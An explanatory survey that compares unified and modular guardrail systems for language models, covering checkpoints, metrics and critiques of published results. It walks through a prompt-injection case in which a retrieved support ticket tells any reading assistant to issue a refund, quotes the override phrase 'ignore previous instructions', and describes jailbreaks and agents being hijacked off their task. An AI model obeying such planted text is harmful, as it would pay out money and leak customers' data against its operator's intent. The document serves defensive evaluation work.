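# Unified and modular guardrail platforms for language models

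## What guardrails check, and what "unified" can mean

A guardrail is a check that sits outside a language model and can block, alter or flag text or actions while the model is in use. Companies place guardrails around chatbots, document-search assistants and agents (systems in which a language model operates tools such as a database or a payment service). The checks look for abusive requests, attempts at manipulation, leaks of personal data and answers with no basis in fact. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Some guardrails are a few lines of pattern matching. Others are guard models, which are trained to judge whether a text is safe or meets a stated criterion.

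Guardrail developers disagree about how much of the work one system can do well and how much needs separate specialist components. The answer depends on where in an exchange a check acts and on what a developer means by "unified".

### Checks outside the model, training inside it

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually by adjusting the model towards answers that human raters prefer. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the results "embedded" rails and contrasts them with "programmable" rails, which a developer writes and a separate program enforces at run time. A business that uses someone else's model cannot easily change its embedded rails, and each new one requires a large set of human ratings. The business can rewrite programmable rails in its own configuration and keep them when it moves to another model. *SEALGuard* (2025) adds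 that further safety training takes a lot of computation and can make a model less creative and responsive.

Training also fails under attack. *DT-Guard* (2026) cites GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that a separate check on the answer can still work after such an attack has succeeded.

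Rebedea and colleagues nonetheless advise against relying on their toolkit alone for safety, and their own test suggests why. They gave equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. Without rails, the model blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. Checks on both input and output raised this to nearly 99%, and the system blocked 2% of the helpful prompts. Most of the blocking therefore came from the model's training, though the rails cut the share of harmful prompts that got through from about 7% to about 1%. The test is small and old, and the toolkit's developers ran it themselves.

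### Five checkpoints in one exchange

A checkpoint is a place in the flow of a request where a guardrail acts. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its open-source NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists five checkpoints: input, retrieval, dialog, tool call ("execution" in NVIDIA's terms) and output. NVIDIA calls the checks at each one "rails" and notes that input and output rails are the most common.

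For example, a customer might ask an online electronics shop's customer-service assistant whether she can still return headphones she bought five weeks ago. The assistant retrieves two documents from the company's files. The returns policy allows returns within 45 days and does not mention how fast refunds arrive. An archived support ticket about the same headphones contains another customer's phone number and a planted instruction for any assistant that reads it to issue a full refund at once. This is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in user text or retrieved material to make the model depart from its operator's instructions. The model drafts a reply saying that she can return the headphones, that the refund will arrive within two days, and that she can call a certain number with questions. Neither document supports the two-day promise, and the number belongs to the other customer.

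The input checkpoint screens the customer's message before it reaches the model. According to NVIDIA, an input rail can reject the message, which ends all further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. Here the question is harmless, so a good check lets it through. A more accurate input check would not catch any of the three faults, because none of them is in the message.

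At the retrieval checkpoint, a guardrail checks the retrieved passages before they enter the model's prompt, and it can drop or edit them. This is the first checkpoint where the planted line is visible. A prompt-injection detector could drop the whole ticket, including the phone number, while a personal-data detector could mask the number but leave the injection in place. Neither can catch the two-day promise, because the model hasn't written an answer yet. Operators sometimes leave retrieved passages unchecked on purpose. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an option to check only the user's own text and skip system instructions, search results and earlier turns. With that setting, and no other check on the documents, the planted line reaches the model.

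The dialog checkpoint steers the conversation more than it filters it. In NeMo Guardrails, a language model first restates the user's message as a short standard phrase, such as "ask about return". According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the dialog rail triggers just after this step, so it can act before any search. If the phrase matches a conversation path that the developer wrote, the software follows that path, which can mean running an action, having the model write a reply, or sending a fixed one. The shop could write a path that answers every question about refund times with an approved sentence. That would prevent the two-day promise without detecting anything, but only for questions the developer foresaw, and our customer never asked when her money would come.

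At the tool-call checkpoint, the guardrail checks which tool the model proposes to use and with what arguments, and then what the tool returns. Suppose the planted line worked and the model requests a full refund. OpenAI offers guardrails that run before and after each tool call, and those that run before it can reject the request with a message or stop the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also describes a pause in which a person approves or refuses a sensitive step such as a cancellation. A check at this point can catch the effect of an injection that the retrieval check missed if it also has access to the customer's question, because a refund request looks ordinary unless one knows that she only asked about the rules. The shop might also give the assistant no power to pay out money. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats such control over execution as a separate layer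 that complements checks on content.

A guardrail at the output checkpoint checks the draft before the customer sees it and can reject or edit it. Simple pattern matching will find the phone number, but it is harder to tell whether the number is a leak. The shop may have good reason to repeat a customer's own number to her, so the check needs her account record or a rule to mask every number. Checking the two-day refund promise requires the documents. Rebedea and colleagues built a fact-checking rail that receives the evidence with the answer and uses a language model to check the answer for groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports it. A guardrail that reads only the answer cannot tell whether the refund promise is supported. It also cannot find the planted line, which does not appear in the draft.

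A guardrail can also flag content without blocking, altering or steering it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a detect mode that only records findings, so an operator can study false alarms before turning on blocking. Microsoft calls this option "annotate" in its Foundry service, but offers it only for plain models. For agents, every control that annotates also blocks.

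Suppliers cut the flow at different places, which makes their claims of coverage hard to compare.

| Checkpoint | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Input rails | User input | Input guardrails |
| Retrieval | Retrieval rails | No separate point | No separate point |
| Dialog | Dialog rails | No separate point | No separate point |
| Tool call | Execution rails | Tool call; tool response (agents only, in preview) | Tool guardrails; human approval |
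| Output | Output rails | Output | Output guardrails |

When an agent searches with a tool, the shop's two documents arrive as a tool response. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, uses "input guardrail" for checks on retrieved data and stored memory as well as on user text. A supplier that advertises "input protection" therefore may or may not check the planted line.

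A platform's settings can also leave some actions unchecked. OpenAI runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so if an agent in the middle issues a refund, the refund tool itself needs a check. In Microsoft's service, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its underlying model, so tool calls are scanned only if that scanning is turned on in the agent's guardrail.

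### One model, one platform, one supplier

Builders use "unified" for three things. The first is a unified model, meaning one guard model that covers several kinds of risk or several checkpoints. *Granite Guardian* (2024) presents a family of such models, which can judge harmful content, jailbreaks and the groundedness of an answer. In *UniGuard* (2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues train one small model to judge the same case presented as a prompt, a response, a conversation or a record of an agent's steps. Neither is a complete guardrail system. UniGuard, for example, returns a safe or unsafe label, so an operator needs other software to mask a phone number and send the rest of the reply.

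A unified platform runs all checkpoints in one runtime, with one configuration and one log, whatever detectors it uses. NeMo Guardrails fits this description. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* lists the company's own safety models, community models, prompts for checking text with a language model, and outside services. NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* lists ActiveFence and PolicyAI among these outside services.

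"Unified" can also mean only that everything comes from one supplier. Amazon sells six kinds of safeguard in one product, but no single model is behind them all. The word filter looks for exact matches, the personal data filter combines statistical detection with fixed patterns, and another safeguard tests answers against logical rules. A customer can also work with one company's software while another company's software does the checking. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service built on NVIDIA's toolkit, and Mozilla.ai's *Bedrock Guardrails* documents a common interface to Amazon's service.

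Designs that mix unified and modular parts are common. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes its system as unified, and the system uses a single model to check for both harmful content and manipulation. But its platform combines that model with a separate, lighter pipeline for personal data. A good score for the model therefore doesn't show whether the model should also handle personal data, or whether the platform as a whole is good.

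These distinctions lead to three positions. Pham and colleagues argue for one guard model that judges a case in whatever form it arrives, and they object to what they call a "zoo of guardrails". The specialist view holds that each risk needs a component built for it. Meta's LlamaFirewall takes this approach and, according to *guardscope* (2026), combines a jailbreak detector, a check that an agent's behaviour matches its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. NVIDIA argues that a single platform should host many detectors and let the operator choose among them.

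### How to read the scores

Comparisons between these designs rely on a few figures, most of them from one small table. Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 messages, 100 of which are unsafe.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe message | 80 | 20 |
| Safe message | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the guard flags by mistake, here 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

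$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

Papers often report this as 71. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of several categories with equal weight, so a rare risk counts as much as a common one.

F1 depends on the share of unsafe messages in the test. If the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, checks 10,000 messages of which 100 are unsafe, it raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. Its precision drops to 14% and its F1 to 0.24. F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of unsafe messages are therefore not comparable, and a guard with a high F1 on a test set with many unsafe cases can still raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

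The score also depends on a threshold. Wang and Li take the raw scores *z* that their model gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict and turn them into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The system flags a text when this probability reaches a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but usually reduces precision. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that guards in production run at a small false positive rate to avoid blocking harmless users. The paper tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The model gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the false positive rate was capped at 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

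Operators who want to block the clear cases automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person also need probabilities they can believe. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. One sorts the guard's decisions into bins *B* by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps by the number of decisions in each bin:

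$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \left| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \right|$$

In the table above, the guard was right 935 times in 1,000. Suppose it made 800 of those decisions with 99% confidence and got 776 (97%) right, a gap of 2 points. It made the other 200 with 90% confidence and got 159 (79.5%) right, a gap of 10.5 points. Its calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of decisions in each group, or 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 3.7 points.

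Real guard models have done much worse. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public datasets, and the lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which promotes a rival guard model, also reports that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard classify well but give less reliable confidence scores. It also measures the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. These errors matter most to an operator who sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers, because the reviewers never see them.

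## The case for one guard model

Supporters of a single guard model point out that the same text often poses more than one kind of risk. A request for bomb instructions framed as role-play is both a harmful request and a manipulation attempt, and a guard has to understand the role-play to judge either. Wang and Li argue that one large language model does this better than the small classifiers in modular systems such as LlamaFirewall, and that those classifiers often miss complex attacks. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, extend the argument to personal data. They train one model both to spot names in a message and to judge whether the message is safe, because both tasks depend on reading the message in context.

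The other arguments for a single guard are practical. The archived ticket in the shop example contains a phone number and a planted instruction. A single guard could find both in one pass, whereas a modular system sends the ticket to two detectors, and someone has to deploy, update and pay for each. If the detectors run one after the other, their delays add up.

An operator with one guard also sets the policy in one place, which matters because a guard's score can vary widely with its settings. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial texts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), switching the largest model from strict to loose raises its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat prompts but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis prompts. Neither mode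 suits both sets because their labellers used different standards for what counts as unsafe. An operator with several detectors would have to find the right setting for each.

Developers have tried at least three guard model designs: a language model that writes its verdict, a small model that labels a text in one pass, and a classifier attached to the protected model.

### A guard that writes its verdict

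OpenGuardrails uses a fine-tuned language model as its guard. Each request can include a list of active risk categories and a threshold along with the text. The software adjusts the guard's instructions to match the list, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. The model card lists 19 categories, including self-harm, profanity and prompt attacks. Our shop could switch off general political topics and keep prompt attacks on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a related approach, in which the model classifies content against a policy that the operator supplies.

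The OpenGuardrails model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category code. Only the gap between its scores *z* for those two words matters, because the formula for the probability of "unsafe" simplifies to:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Suppose a customer writes, "Refund me or you'll be sorry", and the model scores "safe" at 2.0 and "unsafe" at 2.6. The gap of 0.6 gives a probability of about 0.65 that the message is unsafe, so the system flags it at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7. Another customer calls the courier an idiot, and the model scores "safe" at 2.0 again but "unsafe" at 1.6. The gap is −0.4 and the probability about 0.40, so the system flags this message only at the 0.3 threshold.

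Wang and Li label these three thresholds "low", "medium" and "high". They use the same labels for the system's sensitivity, where "high" means that the system acts on weaker signals. A low threshold therefore means high sensitivity, and an operator who wants a stricter guard but confuses the two gets a laxer one.

The formula also gives a single probability for all active categories. A platform that wants to catch even doubtful messages about self-harm, but only blatant profanity, could send each text twice with different categories and thresholds, though this would lose some of the time saved by using one model.

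The threshold's advantage over Qwen3Guard is mostly convenience. Wang and Li count it as an advantage because Qwen3Guard's answers always open with the word "Safety", so the first word doesn't indicate the verdict. But Qwen3Guard also assigns probabilities to the words that follow, and *Safety Reconstructed* measured its confidence.

The OpenGuardrails model also appears to be larger than reported. Wang and Li say they compressed a model with 14 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, "to 3.3B" with a method called GPTQ. GPTQ is a form of quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits but doesn't remove any. The files that OpenGuardrails published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face are in 4-bit format and take up about 10 gigabytes, while 3.3 billion parameters would need less than 2 gigabytes at four bits each. The site's own counter shows 15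 billion parameters. Wang and Li may have got 3.3 by dividing 14 by 4.2, the factor by which they say they cut memory use. OpenGuardrails is larger than most of the guards in its comparison tables.

They report that 95% of requests finish within 275 milliseconds and that quantisation preserved over 98% of the benchmark accuracy, but they publish no scores from before quantisation. They also write that guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous and disguised text, but the developer has since built a guard of about that size for the same two tasks, according to the *OpenGuardrails-Text-4B-0124 Overview*.

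### The evidence for OpenGuardrails

Wang and Li compared their own model with six other families of guard model. They say they followed Qwen3Guard's method, and their figures for the other guards on English responses match those in the Qwen3Guard report to the decimal. They apparently copied these figures and ran only their own model.

| English responses (F1) | OpenGuardrails | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Difference |
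|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 95.4 | 70.5 | +24.9 |
| BeaverTails | 85.3 | 86.6 | −1.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.3 | 86.1 | +1.2 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 78.9 | +6.9 |
| Average of all four | 88.5 | 80.5 | about +8 |
| Average without SafeRLHF | 86.1 | 83.9 | about +2 |

Most of the lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where Wang and Li's model scored 95.4 and no other guard in the table scored above 70.5. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, gives Qwen3Guard-8B an F1 of 90.9 on SafeRLHF and WildGuard 92.5, while the Qwen3Guard report has them at 70.5 and 64.2. Gaps this large suggest that the two papers used different samples or labels from the same dataset. If Wang and Li tested their model on the easier version and copied the other scores from the harder one, most of the 25-point lead is an artefact, but their paper gives too little detail to tell.

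The choice of benchmarks also helps OpenGuardrails. The Qwen3Guard report covers seven sets of English responses, and Wang and Li kept four. On the three they dropped (HarmBench, XSTest and a set of reasoning traces), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 87.2, 92.1 and 84.0 in strict mode. Including them raises its average from 80.5 to 83.6. OpenGuardrails has no scores on those three sets.

On six sets of English prompts, OpenGuardrails averages 87.1 and Qwen3Guard-8B averages 84.3 in loose mode. Using the better of its two modes for each benchmark raises Qwen3Guard's average to 88.3, above OpenGuardrails. Choosing the mode after seeing the scores favors Qwen3Guard, but Wang and Li do not state which threshold they used, or whether they used the same one throughout.

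OpenGuardrails has its largest leads in languages other than English, and the lack of information about its training data is a serious problem here. On the responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual test set, it averages 97.2, against 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. Each of the other guards scores within about two points of its WildGuard result on the English part of PolyGuard, but OpenGuardrails scores 93.5 on English PolyGuard and 85.8 on WildGuard. Training on texts close to one of the test sets can produce this pattern. Wang and Li released 97,000 Chinese samples translated from five datasets that also appear in their tests, but they do not say whether the model trained on these samples.

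None of the six results tables reports jailbreaks or prompt injection separately, although the main claim for the model is that it combines content checks with manipulation checks. None covers long conversations or retrieved documents, and a separate pipeline handles personal data. The results are fair evidence that a large generative guard can compete on ordinary harmful content, but they don't show whether one model can replace several kinds of detector.

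### An encoder that labels text in one pass

A generative guard writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An encoder processes the whole text at once and scores each possible label instead of writing an answer. GLiNER Guard, an encoder, takes the text and label names such as "unsafe" or "address". In one pass, it scores the text as a whole and marks any personal data, so an operator can mask a phone number and send the rest of the reply.

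Minko and colleagues trained three versions on 467,273 examples, 108,702 of which had personal data marked. Two are compact, with about 146 million parameters each. One of these processes the labels separately from the text, so an operator with a fixed policy can compute the labels once and reuse them. The third version, Omni, has 209 million parameters and builds on GLiNER2, an existing general-purpose encoder.

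For their size, the models do well. Omni averaged an F1 of 76.9 across five safety tests and the compact versions about 74. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 75.3. Other large guards did better, with WildGuard at 80.9 and YuFeng-XGuard at 86.4. The gap is widest on multilingual replies, where the compact versions scored below 50 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2. The developers ran these tests themselves, and their training data included the training portion of one benchmark, Aegis 2.0. They also trained the models on passages of at most 384 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a long returns policy would probably have to be split up.

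The design is unified, but its results on personal data depend partly on separate rules. Minko and colleagues built a test of 1,810 synthetic Russian texts, on which their full pipeline with a compact model averaged an F1 of 86.2 across 13 types of personal data. In this pipeline, the model finds only names and addresses, while fixed rules find the other types, such as phone, card and tax numbers. Without the rules and a step that tidies its output, the same model averaged 24.2 and scored 21.8 on phone numbers. Omni on its own averaged 72.8 and scored 87.2 on phone numbers, compared with 60.4 for the rules. But the tidying step cut Omni's score on names from 83.1 to 52.3, apparently because Omni tends to break full names into fragments.

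Minko and colleagues conclude that moderation and personal-data detection share what the model has learned and do not compete for its capacity. They report no test of this, which would require training the same encoder on each task alone and comparing the results. The risk is task interference, a loss of accuracy on one task because the same weights also serve another. Omni did lose some general ability in safety training, with its accuracy at recognising what bank customers want falling from 0.70 to 0.59.

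Speed is the encoder's main selling point. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a compact version handled 194 requests a second under load and answered 99% of them within 0.9 seconds. That beat GLiNER2 by 58%, but the load test included no generative guards. On single requests, the compact version took 0.020 seconds, while the generative guards WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard took 0.744 and 0.051 seconds. The compact version was thus two and a half times as fast as YuFeng-XGuard, the most accurate guard in the tests, though YuFeng-XGuard is more than 50 times its size.

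Minko and colleagues propose a cascade to compensate for weaknesses, in which the encoder classifies high-confidence cases and passes the rest to YuFeng-XGuard. They tested this on PolyGuard.

| Set-up | Share passed on (prompts / responses) | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact encoder alone | none | 66.2 | 49.1 |
| Cascade, passing on cases below 95% confidence | 43% / 35% | 77.4 | 65.0 |
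| Cascade, passing on cases below 99% confidence | 62% / 58% | 81.1 | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | all | 85.8 | 79.2 |

At the 99% setting, the encoder passes well over half of the cases to the second model, and the cascade still scores 9 points lower than YuFeng-XGuard on responses. The gap must come from cases the encoder decided itself, with at least 99% confidence. The operator also has to run two guard models and a set of rules again.

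Other work supports the choice of an encoder. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model with a confusingly similar name. It has 0.3 billion parameters and judges safety, refusals, 14 types of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass. In its developers' tests, it averaged an F1 of 87.7 on prompts, within two points of the best large guard, with up to 16 times the throughput. The developers had planned for a detected jailbreak strategy to override a "safe" verdict, but in their comparison the best average came from a rule that used the harm types and ignored the jailbreak strategies. Adding a task to the same pass therefore does not necessarily improve the verdict.

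Generative guards use even more computation when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), reasoning changed the initial judgment of a guard with 1.24 billion parameters on only about 5% of inputs and took roughly 100 times as much computation. An encoder a third of the guard's size matched its accuracy.

### A classifier attached to the protected model

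When a language model processes a message, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A separate guard repeats much of this work on the same text. PGuard instead attaches a small classifier to the hidden states the protected model already computes. It does not change the model's weights or how the model generates text, so it is still a run-time check, even though it is not fully outside the model.

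At each token *t*, PGuard takes the hidden states *h* from a few selected layers, three in the case of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. A learned vector *w* scores each layer, and PGuard turns the scores into weights *g* and mixes the layers accordingly:

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,w^{\top} h_t^{(i)}}}{\sum_j e^{\,w^{\top} h_t^{(j)}}}, \qquad x_t = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, h_t^{(i)}$$

The simplest version classifies each mixture *x* by itself. Two other versions also remember earlier tokens, because a reply may become harmful only over a whole phrase. One of them keeps running averages of the form

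$$m_t = \alpha h_t + (1 - \alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

for each layer. An average with a large α follows the last few tokens, and one with a small α covers a longer stretch. The other version uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a summary after each token. On Qwen3.5-9B, F1 on responses rose from 79.5 without memory to 83.3 with running averages and 86.0 with the GRU.

PGuard can score a reply as the model writes it, so an operator can stop an unsafe one before the user sees all of it. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. It gives a probability for each of 29 risk categories, including breaches of privacy. It does not mark which words to mask, so the shop could stop the reply containing the other customer's phone number but would need another tool to mask the number.

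PGuard's accuracy is close to that of separate guards. With Qwen3.5-9B, its best versions averaged an F1 of 83.6 on prompts and 86.0 on responses. Qwen3Guard's streaming model got 83.4 and 83.0, its generative model 81.4 and 86.6, and YuFeng-XGuard 83.3 and 88.1. The comparison used PGuard thresholds tuned on held-out data but ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which is a poor fit for some of these prompt sets. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores 14 points higher in Qwen3Guard's own report.

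PGuard also wrongly blocks more harmless prompts that look dangerous. On two test sets of such prompts, PGuard's Qwen3.5-9B versions blocked 14% to 16% on average, compared with 10% for Qwen3Guard's generative model and 4% for YuFeng-XGuard. On ordinary harmless prompts, PGuard blocked 4% to 5%, somewhat fewer than Qwen3Guard.

Unlike Wang and Li, the PGuard team tested manipulation separately. The Qwen3.5-9B versions scored 91.7 to 93.9 on two sets of known jailbreaks, but only 57 to 70 on a set of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard's generative model scored 61.5 on the same injections. The team notes that fixed test sets do not show how well PGuard would resist attackers who adapt over several turns.

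The cost savings are clearer. On a protected model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced output by 0.8% to 2.3%. In a separate test at full load, adding a second large model as a guard raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. This is the best evidence that a unified guard can save time and money. However, the savings come from sharing the protected model's computation, so they would not apply to a unified guard that runs separately.

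PGuard also has 116 thresholds, even though it is a single guard. Each of its 29 categories has four, with separate values for prompts and responses and for text alone and text with images. An operator can be strict about self-harm and relaxed about profanity, which is awkward with OpenGuardrails' single probability, but someone has to calibrate all the thresholds.

Like Minko and colleagues, the developers also tried adding a second guard. PGuard screened everything and YuFeng-XGuard reviewed only what PGuard flagged, so the second guard could not catch anything PGuard missed. On a test with many jailbreak attempts, F1 rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because there were fewer false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with a test containing as few as 62 unsafe cases, in which the second guard would have removed only two false alarms. The evidence that this setup saves compute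 is more convincing. On ordinary traffic PGuard flagged 0.2% of responses, so the more compute-intensive second guard rarely had to run.

PGuard's main drawback is that it depends on the model it protects. For each new model, even one from the same family, the developers have to select the layers again and retrain the classifier. The operator also needs access to the hidden states, so a company that rents a model and receives only its text cannot use PGuard.

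## The case for separate specialist detectors

PGuard catches known jailbreaks far more reliably than prompt injections, and the compact versions of GLiNER Guard leave most kinds of personal data to fixed rules. Supporters of specialist detectors would expect this, because they hold that recognising different kinds of risk takes different information and methods. A leaked card number has a fixed format, insecure code breaks known programming rules, and an agent that has strayed from its task may take steps that each look harmless.

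Proponents also argue that small detectors cost little to run, and that developers can train one, set its threshold and test it without affecting the rest. Engineers can also trace a failure to one detector. If the shop's assistant gives out another customer's phone number, they know to start with the personal-data detector, and they can fix it without retesting the injection detector.

### A method for each risk

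Most payment card numbers end in a check digit that depends on the other digits, so a few lines of code can find strings of the right length and discard about nine in ten of those that are really order or tracking numbers. The code doubles every second digit, starting with the one before the last, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, but changing its last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. Phone numbers have no check digit and people write them in many ways, which may be why GLiNER Guard's largest model beat fixed rules on them.

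Insecure code calls for a different tool. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that copies a database query from a popular web post. The query inserts visitors' input directly into a database command, so a visitor could run commands of their own. The post contains no attack or offensive content, so an injection detector or content moderator would find nothing. A static analyser, which examines the structure of code without running it, can flag the unsafe query. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool for intercepting agents' actions, makes a similar point about a command that deletes every file on a computer. A general content moderator judges the command by the words around it, but the command is dangerous because the deletion can't be undone.

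To detect when an agent has left its task, a guard needs the history so that it can compare each action with the user's request. It also has to tell a diversion from a useful intermediate step. In the shop example, the customer asked for neither a refund nor an order lookup, but the lookup helps to answer her question. Fixed rules struggle with this distinction, and a language model that receives the whole trace has a better chance.

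### LlamaFirewall

Meta built LlamaFirewall from three detectors that follow this division. Meta uses it in production and released it as open source in April 2025.

| Detector | Takes in | Returns | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | User text or tool output, up to 512 tokens at a time | "Benign" or "malicious", with a score | Small encoder |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action | A written assessment and a true-or-false verdict | Prompt to a large language model |
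| CodeShield | Code that a model has written | Any insecure patterns it finds | Static analysis rules |

PromptGuard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. On an A100, a check takes 92 milliseconds with the larger model and 19 with the smaller, according to Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*.

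The first PromptGuard also tried to catch goal hijacking, which is text that diverts a model from its user's task. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false alarms, because the detector had no information about what the user wanted. "Send the summary to this address" is normal from a user but suspicious in a web page. Meta therefore narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques and left subtler hijacking to AlignmentCheck. With the false positive rate held at 1%, recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. This gain can't be attributed to the narrower scope alone, because Meta also changed the training data and the training objective, and it credits the new objective. Meta's private test also covered only jailbreak techniques, which the second version was built to find.

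AlignmentCheck runs after each step the agent takes. The guard model doesn't receive tool outputs directly, which makes it harder for an injection in a web page to manipulate the guard. In one published example, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. When the agent opened an unrelated third site, AlignmentCheck flagged the step. The two checks in that example took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

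On Meta's own benchmark of 300 attacked and 300 harmless scenarios, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijackings with a false positive rate of 2.5%. It did so using Llama 4 Maverick, a large general-purpose model, and the smallest models Meta tried had much higher false positive rates. The argument that specialist detectors are small and cheap to run therefore applies to PromptGuard 2 but not to AlignmentCheck.

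CodeShield first runs a quick scan, which takes about 60 milliseconds and resolves roughly 90% of cases in Meta's own use. The rest get a deeper analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. Meta's researchers labelled 50 pieces of generated code in each of several programming languages and found that 96% of the pieces CodeShield flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it caught 79% of the insecure pieces (its recall).

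Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck alone and together on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. They replayed recorded runs from ten language models, with and without an attack hidden in a tool's output.

| | No guardrail | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 17.6% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 47.7% | 47.0% | 43.1% | 42.7% |

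Together, PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck stopped 90% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. They also stopped about one in ten of the harmless tasks that the agents had completed, mostly because of AlignmentCheck. The paper calls this loss modest, but an operator who sees few attacks might disagree. That operator could run PromptGuard 2 alone and lose only 1.5% of completed tasks, an option that a single combined guard may not offer.

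All the attacks in this test followed one template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against other attacks. The researchers replayed old runs, so attackers couldn't adapt and agents couldn't recover after a false alarm. They also left out CodeShield, so the results don't cover the full system.

### MAS-Guard: three prompts to one model

Specialist detectors can also share a model. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oracle framework for applications with one or more agents. Its three local detectors, called experts, are separate prompts to the same language model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) likewise runs three guardrails for tool use on one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

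MAS-Guard represents whatever happens around an agent as a series of events:

$$e_t = (\tau_t, s_t, r_t, x_t, c_t)$$

Here τ is the type of event, *s* the sender, *r* the receiver, *x* the content and *c* the context, such as earlier messages. Event types include user inputs, tool calls, tool results and messages between agents. Each expert *g* has an eligibility rule, and the software selects the experts whose rules fit the event and the operator's policy Π:

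$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{g_k : \text{eligible}_k(\tau_t, c_t, \Pi) = 1\}$$

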